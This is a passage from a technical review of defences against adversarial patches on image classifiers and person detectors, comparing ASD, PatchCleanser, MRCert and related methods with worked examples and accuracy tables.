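The PatchBlock paper reports results for Brown and colleagues' patches, Karmon and colleagues' patches and an optimised patch for hiding people from a detector, but none for natural-looking patches or unaltered photographs. PatchBlock might detect that a pasted photograph doesn't match its surroundings, but the third step would probably leave the photograph's subject recognisable. Removing 10 or 15 per cent of the information in a picture of a cat may destroy a fine adversarial pattern, but it rarely makes the cat unrecognisable.

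Zhang and colleagues look for strong contrast at several scales. Their defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), protects detectors that locate people. It converts the picture to grey and applies the Haar wavelet transform, which compares the pixels in each 2 × 2 block. If the top row is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, the three differences are

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

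A smooth block with rows 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, 0.52 gives a $D^h$ of 0.02 and zero for the other two differences. A checkerboard block with rows 1, 0 and 0, 1 gives a $D^d$ of 1. ASD combines the three differences into one magnitude, averages it over neighbouring blocks and blurs any area where the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats this on half-size and quarter-size versions of the picture to find coarser patterns.

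An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. If all of a patch's values lie between 0.415 and 0.585, no block inside it can have a magnitude above 0.17, whatever the pattern. The thresholds for the coarser scales rise correspondingly, so the patch passes those too. This attack reduced the defended detector's average precision to 58.78 per cent. Average precision rewards finding every person without false alarms, and 100 per cent is perfect. These patches had even less contrast than ordinary pieces of photographs.

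Zhang and colleagues therefore combine ASD with a detector trained on small-norm adversarial examples, which should make it less sensitive to faint patterns. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN. In every row except the last, the attacker designed the patch or clothing with full knowledge of the defence.

| Attack | Adversarial training only (%) | ASD only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
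| Optimised patch | 55.46 | 58.78 | 88.00 |
| Optimised patch on a T-shirt | 9.59 | 60.16 | 62.04 |
| Optimised texture over all clothing | 29.08 | 15.86 | 70.08 |
| Clothing that imitates camouflage | 39.59 | 4.71 | 54.64 |
| Five natural-looking generated patches | Not reported | Not reported | 89.62–92.67 |

The natural-looking patches in the last row seem harmless, but they were designed for other detectors without this defence. An ordinary optimised patch designed for an undefended detector did no better, leaving the average precision at 93.21 per cent. ASD alone was almost useless against the camouflage clothing, which was restricted to four muted colours that made it look more natural and also limited its contrast. But the clothing covers much more of the person than a patch does, so its success isn't due to its appearance alone.

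Zhang and colleagues also tested NAPGuard, a 2024 detector trained to find naturalistic patches. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 82.13 per cent against the ordinary optimised patch but only 41.31 per cent against the camouflage, hardly better than adversarial training alone.

ASD would probably let most pasted photographs through. The researchers compared optimised patches with 16 pieces cut from ordinary photographs to show that the patches have unusual contrast, so their method treats such pieces as normal. Adversarial training may not help either, because it prepares the detector for small changes to many pixels, whereas a pasted photograph completely replaces the pixels it covers. A photograph with strong fine detail, such as one of a zebra, might still trigger the blurring.

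Detectors trained on examples of patches have a similar weakness. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to separate clean pictures from pictures containing one of Pintor and colleagues' patches. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, their best classifiers were right about 99 per cent of the time. They also tested the classifiers on optimised patches unseen in training, but all ten patches in their dataset came from the same benchmark and none was an ordinary photograph.

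None of these three papers reports a detection score for unoptimised photographs. To measure this, researchers would need photographs selected by a search, randomly chosen photographs pasted in the same way, and unedited scenes that contain posters or packaging. A detector that flags every pasted rectangle would catch the attack but would also flag many harmless collages. If the attacker prints the photograph and puts it in a real scene, its pixels may be no different from those of any other poster.

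### Masking without examining the content

The defence in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does not depend on what a patch looks like. It masks different parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It needs an upper limit on the patch's size to guarantee that at least one mask covers the patch completely.

A picture with a single row of six pixels can show how this works. The patch is at most two pixels wide, and the masks cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, so every pair of neighbouring pixels fits under at least one mask. Suppose the picture shows an envelope, and an attacker has put a photograph of a cat on pixels 1 and 2 to make the classifier label the picture "carton".

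| First mask | Answer | After adding each of the three masks in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1–3 | Envelope | Envelope, envelope, envelope |
| Pixels 3–5 | Carton | Not needed |
| Pixels 4–6 | Carton | Not needed |

The first round gives two votes for "carton" and one for "envelope". PatchCleanser then keeps the mask that produced the minority answer and adds each of the masks in turn. The answer stays "envelope" every time, so PatchCleanser returns it. If all the first-round answers agree, it returns that answer immediately, and if no minority answer stays the same throughout the second round, it returns the majority answer.

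The method is certain to work if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks:

$$F(x\odot m_0\odot m_1)=y\quad\text{for all masks } m_0,m_1$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $x$ the clean picture, $y$ its correct label, and $\odot m$ means covering the pixels under mask $m$. If this condition holds, a wrong answer can't win in any of three ways:

- The first round can't be unanimous for a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and restores the correct answer.
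- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer there too.
- A wrong majority can't win by default, because the mask that covers the patch gives a correct minority answer, and that answer does survive the second round.

The proof doesn't depend on the patch's content, so it covers coloured noise, a generated flower and a photograph of a cat equally. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet the condition. It is a guaranteed minimum for all patches of the permitted size, so it isn't comparable with PatchBlock's 68.65 per cent, which is the result against one particular attack.

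Xiang and colleagues normally use 36 masks. The masks must be larger than the patch, because only six positions per side have to catch a patch anywhere in the picture. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions per side, the step $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this to a 224 × 224 picture and gives the certified accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet.

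| Patch width | Share of picture | Mask width | Share hidden by one mask | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 8% | 62.1 |
| 64 | 8% | 90 | 16% | 46.1 |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 34% | 20.5 |

In the small-patch setting, PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean pictures is 83.9 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the same type of network without the defence. But certified accuracy falls as patches grow, because the classifier has to recognise the object with two large parts of the picture covered. SNAFUE's patches would be about 88 pixels wide at this scale, between the sizes in the last two rows, so PatchCleanser could guarantee the right label for between a fifth and a half of pictures.

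The guarantee holds only for patches within the size limit the defender has assumed. If the defender expects a patch 32 pixels wide and the attacker uses one 88 pixels wide, the masks may not cover it. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. On a sample of 500 pictures, it was 68.2 per cent for a square covering 1 per cent of the picture, but 49.8 per cent when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. Defending against a long, thin viewer comment would require the more general set of masks, designed for rectangles as well as squares.

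Defending against several patches is harder still. For two patches, the defence needs pairs of masks in each round, and the classifier must recognise the object with up to four masks applied. On the same sample, certified accuracy was 45.8 per cent for two patches of 1 per cent each, compared with 63.2 per cent for a single patch of 2 per cent. PatchAttack's targeted version could use ten patches, which would require 20 masks at once. With patches of 4 per cent, each mask would be 74 pixels wide, and 16 of them are enough to cover the picture. No certificate is possible in that case, because the classifier would have to recognise an object in a blank image.

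Masking can also detect a patch without recovering the correct label. An earlier defence called Minority Reports raises an alarm when the classifier's answers disagree across masked copies of the image. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3 per cent against patches covering 2 per cent of the image. However, an attacker can disable the classifier by triggering constant alarms.

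Masking an image can show only that one region determines the label, not whether that region is a pasted patch or a second object that was really in the scene. If a real photograph shows a hippopotamus and an elephant, covering the elephant may change the label from "Indian elephant" to "hippopotamus", just as it would if someone had pasted the elephant in. A person would still have to decide whether "Indian elephant" was a mistake.

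### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser is still a standard point of comparison. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defence, describes it as the state of the art and uses the same ImageNet patch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 per cent. More recent work addresses a gap in PatchCleanser's guarantee. It applies to a clean picture whose correct label the tester knows, but a system in use receives pictures that may already contain a patch.

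A defence can check whether the classifier's answer stays the same under every pair of masks, without knowing the correct label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check never certifies a successfully attacked version of a certifiable picture. One of the masks covers the patch and restores the original answer, so the answers do not all agree.

MRCert therefore treats clean and patched pictures differently. If no pair of masks changes the answer, MRCert accepts it, and certifies it if adding a third mask never changes it either. If some pair does change the answer, MRCert looks for one mask after which no two further masks change it. That mask has probably covered a patch, so MRCert returns the answer given with the mask in place. It certifies this answer if, with some first mask in place, no three further masks change it. The additional masks allow for a picture that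 may already contain one patch and could have received another.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE and VOT. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT combines answers based on different parts of the picture. In the table, "round-trip" means the defence can certify both the clean picture and every version of it with one patch added.

| Patch width | Defence | Accuracy, clean (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Round-trip certified accuracy (%) |
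|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | Impossible |
| 16 | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 16 | VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | Impossible |
| 32 | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |
| 32 | VOT | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |

PatchCleanser reached 62.1 per cent in 2021 for patches covering 2 per cent of the picture, the area of a patch 32 pixels wide. None of these newer figures is higher, but the networks and training methods differ, and PatchCURE is designed to reduce computation as well as increase accuracy.

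Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with real optimised patches. Among the pictures that the attack made the unprotected classifier mislabel, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1 per cent when the patches were 16 pixels wide and 24.8 per cent when they were 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE certified none of these pictures, but it labelled more of the full 500 correctly than MRCert did, 62.2 per cent compared with 49.0 per cent for the larger patches. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for a user who only needs correct labels as often as possible, but MRCert can also identify some labels that are safe to rely on.

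The certificate assumes that the incoming picture has at most one patch, no larger than expected. MRCert's round-trip guarantee for one patch requires the same condition as PatchCURE's guarantee for two. PatchCURE couldn't certify any 224 × 224 picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more, so MRCert's round-trip guarantee also covers no pictures at that size. A 48 × 48 patch fills less than 5 per cent of the picture, while SNAFUE's photographs fill about 15 per cent.
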